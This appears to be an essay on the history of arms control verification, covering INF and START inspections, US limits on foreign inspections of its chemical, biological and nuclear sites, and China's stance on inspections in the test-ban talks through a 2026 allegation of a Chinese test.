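Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, with on-site inspection where necessary. The first binding change came in talks on conventional forces. Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, had been meeting in Stockholm since 1984 to agree on measures that would make a surprise attack less likely. Soviet negotiators had resisted inspection, arguing as before that it was spying. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm and announced that his government would accept inspection.

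The document the conference adopted in September required states to announce large military exercises at least 42 days in advance. If a state doubted that another was complying, it could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They could then spend 48 hours inspecting the area from the ground, the air or both.

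No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, coincidentally the same number Khrushchev had offered, and the host could keep inspectors away from sensitive sites. In August 1987, American officers used the new right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. This was a fairly mild test of the new policy, since the inspectors could see only troops in the field and no secret factories or missiles, but Soviet officers now had to let them in at short notice.

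### How the INF inspections worked

In December 1987, Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (State Department, 1987), which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The United States had 846 of these and the Soviet Union 1,846. The best known was the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads.

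A former inspector, writing in The American Conservative, stresses that inspection had been peripheral to arms control until the INF Treaty made it the main means of verification. The treaty's complete ban helped by making violations easier to identify. After the three-year elimination period, any missile of a banned type was a violation, whereas under a treaty that allows 300 missiles, an inspector who finds one has to know whether it is the 301st.

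There were five kinds of inspection.

| Type | Purpose | When | Notice before arrival | Largest team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | 16 hours | 10 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | During the three-year elimination period | 72 hours | 20 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site no longer did prohibited work | Within 60 days of its scheduled closure | 16 hours | 10 |
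| Quota, or short-notice | Look for missiles at current and former sites | 20 a year for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five | 16 hours | 10 |
| Portal monitoring | Check what left a factory | Continuously, for up to 13 years | Permanent presence | 30 |

Each side could carry out up to 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. A team landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. Within an hour, the host had to stop anything that might be a prohibited missile from leaving the site, and it had nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors then had 24 hours to look around, plus up to eight more if the host agreed.

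Inspectors could visit only sites that were, or had once been, on an agreed list, because Washington had by then given up its demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Many missiles were on allied territory, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that the host countries also had to consent to inspections.

Inspectors carried tape measures, scales and radiation detectors. They could examine a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold a prohibited item. If their escorts could not explain something ambiguous, inspectors could ask them to photograph it and could keep a copy. The detectors were useful at former SS-20 bases where the Soviet Union now kept the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with one warhead. Because the SS-20 had three warheads, it gave off a different pattern of neutrons, which inspectors could measure without opening the canister.

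Each inspection produced two original copies of a report, one for each government. A photograph in Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, a history of the US agency that ran the program, shows an American captain and a Soviet colonel signing one of these reports in May 1991, just after they witnessed the destruction of the last of 654 SS-20 missiles. According to a summary on the Federation of American Scientists website, the agency carried out 452 inspections in all, in addition to its permanent monitoring at a Soviet factory, and escorted 270 foreign teams.

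### Votkinsk and Magna

That factory was the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow. It had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s. The two missiles' first stages looked so alike from the outside that the Soviet Union might have kept making SS-20s under cover of SS-25 production. The treaty therefore let the United States keep inspectors at the gates.

The treaty gave the Soviet Union the same right at a former missile production plant, because the United States had no factory of the same kind. Soviet inspectors went to a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Up to 30 inspectors could live at each site. The first 22 Soviet inspectors arrived on July 2, 1988, according to the federation's *Initial Inspections at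 Votkinsk*.

American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the road and rail exits and patrolled the perimeter, but had no right to enter the plant. Vehicles too small to hold an SS-20 first stage could leave without a search. The inspectors could measure larger loads and look inside for missiles. When a missile canister came out by rail, they could measure and weigh it, and eventually pass it through an X-ray system called CargoScan, which imaged only enough of the missile to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20. They could also have up to eight canisters a year opened and look inside.

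Disputes began before the inspectors arrived. In the spring of 1988, Soviet officials said that inspectors could examine only containers big enough for a complete missile, although a single missile stage would fit into a smaller container. The US Senate delayed its debate on the treaty until Moscow accepted the American interpretation in May. During the first weeks at Votkinsk, the American team often met plant managers and Soviet escorts to discuss construction schedules, technical data on the monitoring equipment and whether the Soviet inspectors in Utah were getting equal treatment.

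The most serious dispute concerned CargoScan, the machine the Americans used to image missiles inside their canisters. Soviet officials worried that it might reveal more about the SS-25 than the treaty allowed, and the two sides argued over the procedures for using it. In March 1990 the plant sent missiles out before the Americans had imaged them, and Washington protested that this was a violation. The two governments then settled the procedures, and imaging went ahead. The Soviet concern was reasonable, but the Americans had no other quick way to be sure what was in the canisters.

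Americans also worried about security. The plant at Magna belonged to a private company, Hercules, and also made motors for missiles that the treaty did not cover. The Federation of American Scientists history describes nearly seven months of preparation, during which every employee and senior manager was trained on the treaty and on security. The treaty was also the first arms control agreement to put the two countries' factories under 24-hour foreign observation, so neither side had experience with it.

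### START I

NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security, describes the INF inspections as an example for later treaties, including START I. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I in July 1991, limiting each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 accountable warheads. Because missiles remained legal, each side now had to verify how many the other had and roughly how many warheads they carried. The treaty provided for 12 kinds of inspection, plus portal monitoring, and required each side to share the data that its missiles transmitted during test flights.

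Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and check that it carried no more warheads than its type was supposed to. The host removed the nose cone but could first cover the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the host claimed an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

START I also allowed inspections for suspected secret production of mobile missiles, but guaranteed access only at a short list of named plants. Elsewhere, one side could request a special visit, but the other could refuse. The treaty was far more detailed than the INF Treaty, but it did not give inspectors a general right to investigate their suspicions.

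### Why did Moscow change its mind?

The change in Soviet leadership fits the timing best. Akhromeyev's announcement in Stockholm came 17 months after Gorbachev took office. Soviet missiles, factories and geography had hardly changed in that time, and the armed forces still disliked inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that Gorbachev's government came to doubt the military's reasons for secrecy. It also wanted to convince the West that Soviet policy had changed. But earlier Soviet leaders had shown some flexibility too. Khrushchev had offered three inspections, and Brezhnev had signed a treaty that admitted observers.

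Economic pressure alone is a weaker explanation. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, when Moscow still preferred treaties that needed no inspectors, and eliminating one class of missiles saved little money. Economic pressure more convincingly explains why Moscow wanted better relations with the United States and a slower arms race overall, and so why it would tolerate more leakage to get an agreement.

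Soviet military secrets had also lost some of their value. In the 1950s Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness. By the 1980s the Soviet Union had roughly as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and satellites had been photographing its missile bases for 25 years. Inspectors at Votkinsk could still learn useful things, but they would no longer find that the country was unable to defend itself. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. But parity had existed since the 1970s, so it can explain why Gorbachev could accept the risk of inspections but not why his predecessors refused them.

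Reciprocity was probably necessary, and it shaped the details of the inspections. The Federation of American Scientists history stresses that what one side did at Votkinsk affected what the other did at Magna, which gave both a reason not to ask for too much. Magna is the best evidence of how much equal treatment mattered politically, since the Soviet Union had far less to verify there than the United States had at Votkinsk. But reciprocity was not enough. The quotas proposed in 1963 would also have been reciprocal, and they failed. The Baruch Plan most clearly lacked reciprocity, because it would have left the American arsenal in place during the early stages.

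Finally, missiles are large objects that inspectors can count and measure from the outside, whereas an underground test is over within seconds and inspectors who look for it afterwards have to search a wide area. This difference made the missile treaties easier to accept than a test ban, and it helps to explain why inspectors could check compliance without learning much else. It also explains the limits on access. Soviet and American inspections relied on tape measures, X-rays, neutron detectors and covers over the warheads, and neither treaty let inspectors see how a warhead worked. It does not explain why the two countries accepted inspections when they did, because the SS-20 was just as easy to count in 1980 as in 1987.

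## Which inspections has the United States refused on its own territory?

As long as Moscow refused foreign inspectors, Washington could demand inspections without thinking much about hosting them. When the Soviet Union began to accept them in 1987, American officials had to decide which of their own sites to open. They opened some, including missile bases and the plant at Magna, but withdrew their demand for unrestricted inspections. Since then, Congress and several presidents have also limited or rejected access to American chemical, biological and nuclear sites.

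### "Anywhere, anytime"

The demand for unrestricted access began with chemical weapons. The White House's secret directive *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984) records President Reagan's decision to propose "anywhere-anytime" challenge inspections of military sites and others that governments owned or controlled. He wanted to raise the risk that cheats would be exposed. The rule would have favored the United States, where private companies made most chemicals, over the Soviet Union, where the state owned industry. Reagan also ordered work on protecting sensitive American sites unrelated to chemical weapons, so the White House knew from the start that inspections could expose other secrets.

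Vice President George Bush presented the draft treaty that April to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. According to the official record, *CD/PV.260*, he called the draft's approach to verification "an entirely new concept". The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted his demand for inspections "anywhere, any time, and no right of refusal". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union dismissed the draft immediately.

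In March 1987, the United States made a similar demand in the INF talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S* (1987) reported that about 200 Soviet inspectors would work at six to 14 American missile facilities. Each side could also visit other sites it suspected, and refusing a visit would violate the treaty. The newspaper's *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* quoted an official who acknowledged that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. He expected them not to, because the United States could then ask to see KGB headquarters.

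The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) reports that the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting much of this. On August 6 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also accepted challenge inspections for chemical weapons, with no right of refusal. On August 25 American negotiators in the INF talks presented a much weaker plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that it permitted far fewer surprise inspections and no longer stationed inspectors at missile factories.

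Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted the original proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, worried that Moscow would use verification to acquire technology unrelated to arms control. Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, said the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. But Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, argued in March that the United States had more to learn from Soviet sites than the Soviets had from American ones.

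The State Department denied that it had softened its position. Officials said that a complete ban on the missiles, which Gorbachev had agreed to in July, was easier to verify than a limit of 100 warheads on each side. Reagan made a similar argument in September, when he called the revised draft "a logical progression" (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban was a good reason to drop monitoring at factories that would have to stop making the missiles, but a weaker reason to cut challenge inspections, since it made hidden missiles no easier to find. Michael Krepon, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that searches for hidden weapons were worth much, because inspectors could open many secret doors without being sure they had found everything.

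Both motives probably mattered. Officials openly cited both espionage and the new ban, but it is hard to say which mattered more because much of the evidence about the internal dispute comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. Time also reported that some hard-liners had supported strict inspections so that the Soviets would reject a treaty, which fits Gallagher's argument that opponents can use verification to block agreements.

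Conservatives complained that the new plan could not guarantee Soviet compliance, while some supporters of arms control regretted losing a precedent for stricter inspections. But the treaty signed in December restored permanent monitoring at one plant in each country.

The United States kept its original demand for longer in the chemical weapons talks, but by August 1991 it had joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing looser inspections. France and Canada led the opposition, while China and most developing countries wanted even looser rules. Elisa Harris, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that Bush, now president, was arguing against the kind of intrusive inspections he had demanded in 1984. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which he signed in January 1993, kept challenge inspections but combined them with managed access.

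### Conditions on chemical weapons inspections

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, subject to 28 conditions (US Senate 1997). The vote was 74 to 26, according to a statement by President Clinton archived by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Congress wrote several of the conditions into the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which became law on October 21, 1998 (US Code).

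Section 307 of the act lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". This threshold is low because a possible threat is enough, and the section does not require a court or Congress to agree. The Senate was much less cautious about inspections abroad. Its conditions require the president to seek a challenge inspection "on an urgent basis" if he finds persuasive evidence that another member is violating the convention in a way that threatens American security.

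The act also prohibits sending samples taken by inspectors in the United States to "any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". *House Document 105-77* records Clinton's certification to Congress that no samples would leave. A sample from a chemical plant may reveal details of a company's production process as well as the presence of a banned chemical. But if the analysis must be done in the country under inspection, other states may have less confidence in the result.

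The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that these provisions protect national security and commercial secrets. It also reports that supporters of the convention object that blocking a challenge inspection violates a basic premise of the treaty and that the rule on samples weakens confidence in verification. Other countries could cite the American rules to justify similar rules. This objection is hard to answer because a state with something to hide would benefit more from a right of refusal than a complying state would.

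The US Constitution protects people and companies against unreasonable searches, so an owner can refuse to admit inspectors "for any reason or no reason", and the government then needs a warrant. For a routine inspection, it has to show a judge that the site is subject to inspection and that the inspectors chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that a search would find evidence of a violation.

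A foreign government that suspects a site because of a satellite photograph or a secret informant might not have enough evidence to persuade an American judge, or might not want to disclose it. Under another of the Senate's conditions, the convention cannot require anything the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". The convention allows a host to take account of constitutional limits on searches, so the warrant rules are easier to defend than the president's power to refuse. The warrant rules could also apply to compute monitoring, because private companies own most of the large AI data centers in the United States.

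Congress added further protection for companies. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. Inspectors cannot examine prices, sales, personnel records or research data unless the convention requires it. A company can seek compensation from the US government if an inspection leads to unauthorized disclosure of its secrets.

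The same act makes it illegal to willfully obstruct an authorized inspection. It also allows warrants for routine inspections of commercial chemical plants, with a national limit of 20 inspections a year for the lower-risk categories. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 despite what it called the intelligence community's "low level of confidence" that it could monitor compliance.

### The rejection of the biological weapons protocol

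Those doubts had more influence four years later, on July 25, 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no inspection system, and its members had been negotiating the protocol since 1995 to strengthen compliance. The draft would have required states to declare some of their biological facilities and accept visits there. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not improve verification.

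Mahley contrasted biological weapons with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognizable equipment. A chemical plant missing from a country's declaration would itself arouse suspicion. But almost any sizable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list was always changing. States could declare only some of their facilities, and inspectors could visit only some of the declared ones.

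A hypothetical example shows why he thought this would deter few cheats. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 and receives ten random visits a year. If a secret program is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, inspectors have a 0.1 percent chance of visiting it in a given year. Intelligence could improve those odds, but a state could also keep its secret program out of the declared sites.

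The visits could still reveal legitimate secrets. A factory's capacity might show how large a market its owner expected, and its layout might show why it was efficient. The United States also had the largest biodefense program that any participant had described, and Mahley said that declarations comprehensive enough to cover all such work would expose too much sensitive information. His argument closely matches Vaynman and Volpe's account of the "dead zone". He also claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. If so, Coe and Vaynman's two requirements could not both be met.

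Mahley also had constitutional objections. The United States wanted exceptions that would help the protocol through the Senate. He conceded that other states could in theory abuse such exceptions, but said that any abuse would be obvious. He also said that the United States did not abuse them, a claim other governments had to take largely on trust.

James Leonard, a former US ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, had testified to Congress alongside Mahley two weeks earlier. Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) reports Leonard's view that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would still make the United States safer. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, the arms control specialists Pearson, Dando and Sims called the rejection "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Leonard's argument is more useful, because a protocol can be worth having even if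 it catches few cheats. Mahley would reply that a small benefit did not justify the risk to American secrets, but he did not estimate the benefit or the risk.

*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports that the negotiations collapsed after Mahley's speech. They might have failed anyway. Mahley quoted another delegation that wanted to remove all protection for company secrets from the text, and said that some participants wanted the protocol to end controls on biotechnology exports.

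### A fissile material treaty without inspectors

A fissile material cutoff treaty (FMCT) would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. The United States had supported a verifiable treaty since the 1990s. On July 29, 2004, Jackie Sanders, its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said that a policy review had raised serious concerns that "realistic, effective verification of an FMCT is not achievable" (Sanders 2004, *Effective verification of an FMCT is not achievable*). She said that Washington still wanted a binding ban, which it now proposed to negotiate without inspections.

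The State Department's main reasons, according to the press report *U.S. Shifts Stance on Nuclear Treaty*, were that an adequate inspection system would be expensive and so extensive that it could threaten the core security interests of important signatories, and that even then the United States would not have high confidence in the results. American diplomats added in a statement that October, also in the archive of the Acronym Institute, that a treaty without verification would be much quicker to negotiate.

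In reply, the Arms Control Association noted that the IAEA secretariat had concluded in 1995 that it could verify a cutoff with a system much like its existing safeguards. The association accused the administration of adopting a policy of "trust, but don't verify". Japan still wanted an effectively verifiable treaty, according to Tyson (2004). A few days later, Tyson reported that Australia had suggested a narrower system, in which inspectors would check only material produced after the treaty took effect and the plants that made it.

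The Australian proposal would not have covered older military stocks, which answers part of the security objection. The United States had produced no fissile material for weapons for more than 15 years, and Sanders said that its production plants had shut down, so inspectors there would have had little current production to see. These facts do not answer the American concern that routine visits to declared sites might miss secret plants in other countries.

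The Obama administration accepted a negotiating mandate that called for effective verification. Ford (2009) complained in *FMCT Verification* that the administration had not explained why the earlier conclusion was wrong. Two administrations had reached different judgments about the same verification problem within five years.

### What Washington did accept

The United States has also admitted IAEA inspectors, although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognizes to accept safeguards. The US Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and broader access than ordinary safeguards, took effect in 2009. It excludes access to activities of "direct national security significance" to the United States, and to places and information associated with them, and Washington decides what qualifies. States without nuclear weapons can use managed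 access under their own protocols, but they have no comparable national security exclusion.

The difference partly reflects the treaty's purpose. Safeguards elsewhere check that a country is not making nuclear weapons, but the United States may legally have them. Inspections of American civilian plants mainly show that the United States will bear some of the same burdens as other countries, so they are weak evidence that it would accept inspections of a military activity.

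Inspections of American missiles are stronger evidence, because they took place at working military bases. Soviet teams carried them out under the INF Treaty, and Russian teams later did so under New START. In 1986 the United States also became the first member of the Conference on Disarmament to tell the conference the size and location of its chemical weapons stocks. By 2004 it had removed about 200 tons of fissile material from its military stockpile, and had eliminated much of that material or placed it under international safeguards.

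The United States has been most willing to open agreed sites where inspectors look for specific objects, especially when its rival has to do the same. It has resisted searches of unlisted places and visits to laboratories that also do secret work. Given this pattern, its refusals are less surprising than they would seem from the speeches of 1984, but its support for strict verification in principle is a poor guide to what it will accept at home.

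## What did China seek in the test-ban talks, and what has it done since?

In 1991 China gave guarded approval to the looser chemical weapons inspections that the United States by then wanted, according to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). The two governments were much further apart on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Conference on Disarmament negotiated between January 1994 and August 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. Medeiros (2001) writes that the American and Chinese positions at first appeared irreconcilable, partly because the two governments disagreed over on-site inspections and national technical means.

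The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) was the first major disarmament treaty that China helped to negotiate from beginning to end, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, CISAC's summary of a study that Zou Yunhua (1999) wrote for Stanford University. Zou had served on the Chinese delegation and attended meetings on seismic monitoring and inspections. Her account favors her own side, whose attitude was "serious and responsible" in the summary's words. Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva, had earlier campaigned for a test ban, but she interviewed both the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, and his American counterpart, Stephen Ledogar. In both accounts, China held out over inspections until late in the talks.

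### Keeping the option to test

China was still testing nuclear weapons when the talks began, and it did not want them to finish before 1996, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). It tested again in May 1995, less than three days after the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely.

The other nuclear powers were also trying to protect their weapons programs. The United States wanted to permit tests with the explosive power of up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Britain preferred a threshold of 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia at least 10 tons, and France reportedly 100 to 300 tons. China officially opposed any release of nuclear energy, the strictest position of the five. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) describes this position mainly as a way to block a threshold of a few kilograms, which China believed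 only the United States had the technology to exploit. If there had to be a threshold, China reportedly wanted one in the hundreds of tons. France and the United States stopped seeking a threshold in August 1995.

China also sought its own exemption for nuclear explosions "purely for scientific research or civilian applications". It argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised the benefits of such explosions to countries without nuclear weapons. Almost everyone else objected that the explosions could yield data useful for weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had also found that the cost and contamination outweighed the benefits for mining and construction. Russia showed some early interest in keeping the option but said it would not hold up an agreement over it.

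By late 1995, many negotiators feared that China was using its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions to delay the talks until the 1996 elections produced an American administration that opposed the treaty. China's later conduct counts against this suspicion. It dropped the demand in return for a clause that lets a conference, held every ten years, consider allowing such explosions if any member asks. It also announced a halt to its own tests and signed the treaty on September 24, 1996, the day it opened for signature.

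### Inspection as a last resort

When seismic readings were ambiguous, inspectors would look for aftershocks, leaking radioactive gases, craters and underground cavities. The United States, Britain and France wanted inspectors to arrive quickly because aftershocks fade and some of the gases are short-lived.

China feared espionage and interference in its internal affairs. It wanted up to three days of compulsory consultation with the suspected country, followed by up to three weeks to consider the inspection request and prepare. A first inspection could last 15 days and a more intrusive second one 30 days, and each would require a separate vote. By the time inspectors reached the site, some of the best evidence, such as gases and aftershocks, might have disappeared. Pakistan replied that a country could hide a test well enough to make this evidence negligible from the start. If so, fast inspections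 would achieve less than the Americans hoped, though they would still help against a careless violator.

Many of China's demands had support from other countries, as Johnson's account of the early positions shows.

| Country | When to inspect | Use of national intelligence to justify a request | Preferred vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Quickly, in phases | Any kind | As simple as possible |
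| Russia | As an exception, after trying other means | Data like those from the treaty's own sensors, but no intercepted messages or human sources | Two-thirds in favor |
| China | As a last resort, after compulsory consultation | None | Two-thirds in favor |
| India | As a last resort, after compulsory consultation | Objections similar to China's | Two-thirds or three-quarters in favor |
| Pakistan | As a last resort, after compulsory consultation | None | Two-thirds or three-quarters in favor |

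Israel, which usually sided with Washington, was in some ways more restrictive than China. It wanted ten days of compulsory consultation and the right to exclude sensitive places from the start, because it worried that its neighbors would demand frequent inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona.

All five nuclear powers opposed some forms of openness. They rejected proposals from Australia and Canada for transparency measures at former test sites, where a secret test would be easiest to prepare.

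### What evidence counts

The dispute over evidence was partly about inequality. The United States had far better satellites and seismic sensors than most other countries at the talks, so a rule accepting national intelligence would have given it more opportunities to accuse others than they had to accuse it. China called such intelligence "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and both China and Pakistan said they had already been victims of false American intelligence. Ledogar's side pointed to Iraq, whose nuclear program international inspectors had missed until 1991, as proof that an international system could not be the only source of evidence.

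China suggested putting more of the verification technology under international control. It proposed that members jointly pay for satellites devoted to the treaty and about 60 sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations considered the satellites too expensive, some experts doubted that the sensors could distinguish explosions from lightning, and neither idea was adopted. The proposal would have given every member access to the data, which fits China's stated concern about unequal capabilities. However, it would have done much less to detect underground tests than tests in the atmosphere or space.

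Germany also challenged the United States over unequal capabilities. The United States wanted the treaty's data center to process and distribute measurements but leave the analysis to governments, very few of which had the expertise. Germany argued publicly that the center should do much more filtering for them, and the United States accepted a compromise in May 1996.

China and the United States each treated their position on national intelligence as a condition for a treaty. China said in September 1995 that it would not accept inspections triggered by national technical means or by "any other information", a phrase others had been using to soften the idea. Ledogar said that excluding such information would make the treaty unacceptable to Washington. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, settled the matter largely in the United States' favor. An inspection request may rely on the treaty's monitoring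 network, on a country's own technical information or on both, if it respects generally recognized principles of international law. Negotiators understood this condition to rule out evidence from espionage but not seismic readings or satellite images.

### Thirty votes out of 51

Any member state may request an inspection, but the treaty's 51-member Executive Council decides whether it goes ahead. Negotiators considered two kinds of voting rule. Under a "red light" rule, an inspection would proceed unless the Council voted to stop it. An Iranian draft would have required the votes of three-quarters of the Council to stop the first phase. Under a "green light" rule, an inspection would need a vote in favor, so members who abstained would help the suspected country.

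China wanted inspections to require approval by two-thirds of the Council, or 34 members. In May 1996 Ramaker proposed a simple majority, or 26. The United States said it could accept this. Sha refused, saying that sending inspectors was a matter of substance and that the rule was a "make or break" issue. He feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber China on the Council. After checking that Britain, France and Russia would agree, he offered three-fifths. Washington did not want China to abandon the treaty, as India was doing, and the United States and China settled on at least 30 votes, slightly below three-fifths. This was the only substantive change to Ramaker's draft of June 28.

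The voting rule somewhat affects how easily a suspected country can block an inspection. If China were on the Council, it would need 21 other members to withhold their support under the final rule, compared with 25 under a simple majority and 17 under its own proposal. The groups for North America and Western Europe and for Eastern Europe have 17 seats between them. If all 17 favored an inspection, they would need 13 more votes under the final rule, compared with nine under a simple majority. That four-vote difference could decide a close case, but it hardly justifies the threats to abandon the treaty. As in the 1963 argument over three or seven inspections, the dispute over a number reflected a much larger disagreement about trust.

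### Once inspectors arrive

The treaty requires inspectors to arrive within a week of the request, rather than allowing the three weeks of preparation that China had wanted. An inspection can last 60 days, and a majority of the Council can extend it by up to 70 more. Inspectors start with the less intrusive methods and must win a further vote before they can drill for radioactive material underground. Once an inspection has begun, stopping it takes a majority of the Council, so a divided Council then favors the inspectors instead of the host.

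On the site, the host can use managed access, which Russia and Israel had pressed hard for. The country that requested the inspection can send up to three observers, but the host must approve each one. If the Council decides that a request was frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting country pay for the inspection or impose other penalties, including suspending its rights as a member.

China gained an affirmative vote with a higher threshold, penalties for abuse and the exclusion of espionage. It dropped its proposals for a ban on national technical means, a long timetable, monitoring satellites and an exemption for peaceful explosions. It had also wanted the nuclear powers to pledge in the treaty never to use nuclear weapons first, which the other four opposed. The CISAC summary says China was not entirely satisfied but considered the text balanced and the best available. It also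 says China wanted a peaceful environment for economic development, which helps explain why it accepted inspections it still distrusted.

The concession on national technical means is the most informative, because China had ruled it out in writing less than a year earlier. Coe and Vaynman's theory is a plausible explanation, since the final terms reduced what a hostile state could learn or gain from an inspection. But China also knew that it might never have to host an inspection, because it had insisted that every state capable of testing join before the treaty took effect, and India was already refusing.

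### Signature without ratification

The treaty will enter into force 180 days after all 44 countries named in it have ratified it, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The 44 include the five recognized nuclear powers, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that nine of them, including China and the United States, have still not ratified it.

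In October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty. Sha said the outcome would damage future disarmament talks, according to The Independent. He promised that China would not test before its own legislature ratified the treaty, adding that "we will never adopt double standards." China has still not ratified. In a 2014 China Daily article, a member of a group of senior figures who promote the treaty recalled that the United States had put great pressure on China during the talks, and argued that Washington should then have led the way on ratification. The complaint about American conduct is fair, but it does not explain why China could not ratify before the United States, as Britain and France did.

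China has cooperated with the monitoring network, though slowly. Chinese stations took their first formal step toward certification in 2013, 17 years after China signed the treaty, according to the CTBTO, the Vienna organization preparing to implement it. That year China installed one of its last stations, at Kunming, which detects low-frequency sound waves, and agreed to host a workshop on inspection techniques. The CTBTO reports that its current head, Robert Floyd, later visited several stations and China's National Data Centre. In October 2025 the foreign ministry cited progress in certifying stations as proof that China was meeting its obligations, according to Global Times (2025).

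American and Chinese specialists had earlier worked together on simulated inspections too (Filarowski 1998, *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*). Simulations and sensors are easier to accept than a foreign team with a mandate to investigate a suspected violation, so this cooperation is weak evidence of how China would respond to a real inspection request.

### The event of June 22, 2020

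On February 6, 2026, the United States for the first time directly accused China of breaking the test ban. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, alleged at the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said China had used a large cavity to muffle the explosion, a method that had worried American officials during the early test-ban talks. In 2019 the State Department had said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but had not called this a violation.

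The public evidence is a magnitude 2.75 tremor near Lop Nur, China's former test site in Xinjiang. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded it. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, compared the signal with past explosions and earthquakes and called it a "probable explosion", saying it did not resemble a mining blast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

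Independent experts were less certain. Floyd said the monitoring network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that this data alone was not enough to identify their cause with confidence. The network can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that Floyd had at first said the network recorded nothing that indicated an explosion, and says it is unclear why his account changed. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found that the balance of waves in the signal was consistent with an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can produce a similar pattern, especially when the readings come mostly from one good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

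A muffled test is also hard to measure. In rock like that at Lop Nur, a cavity might make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites. A 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Tests of around 400 tons could help a country improve its weapon designs, while explosions below 100 tons would be useful mainly for safety work and simple low-yield devices. The possible violation therefore matters, but nobody outside government can yet say whether it happened or how large the explosion was.

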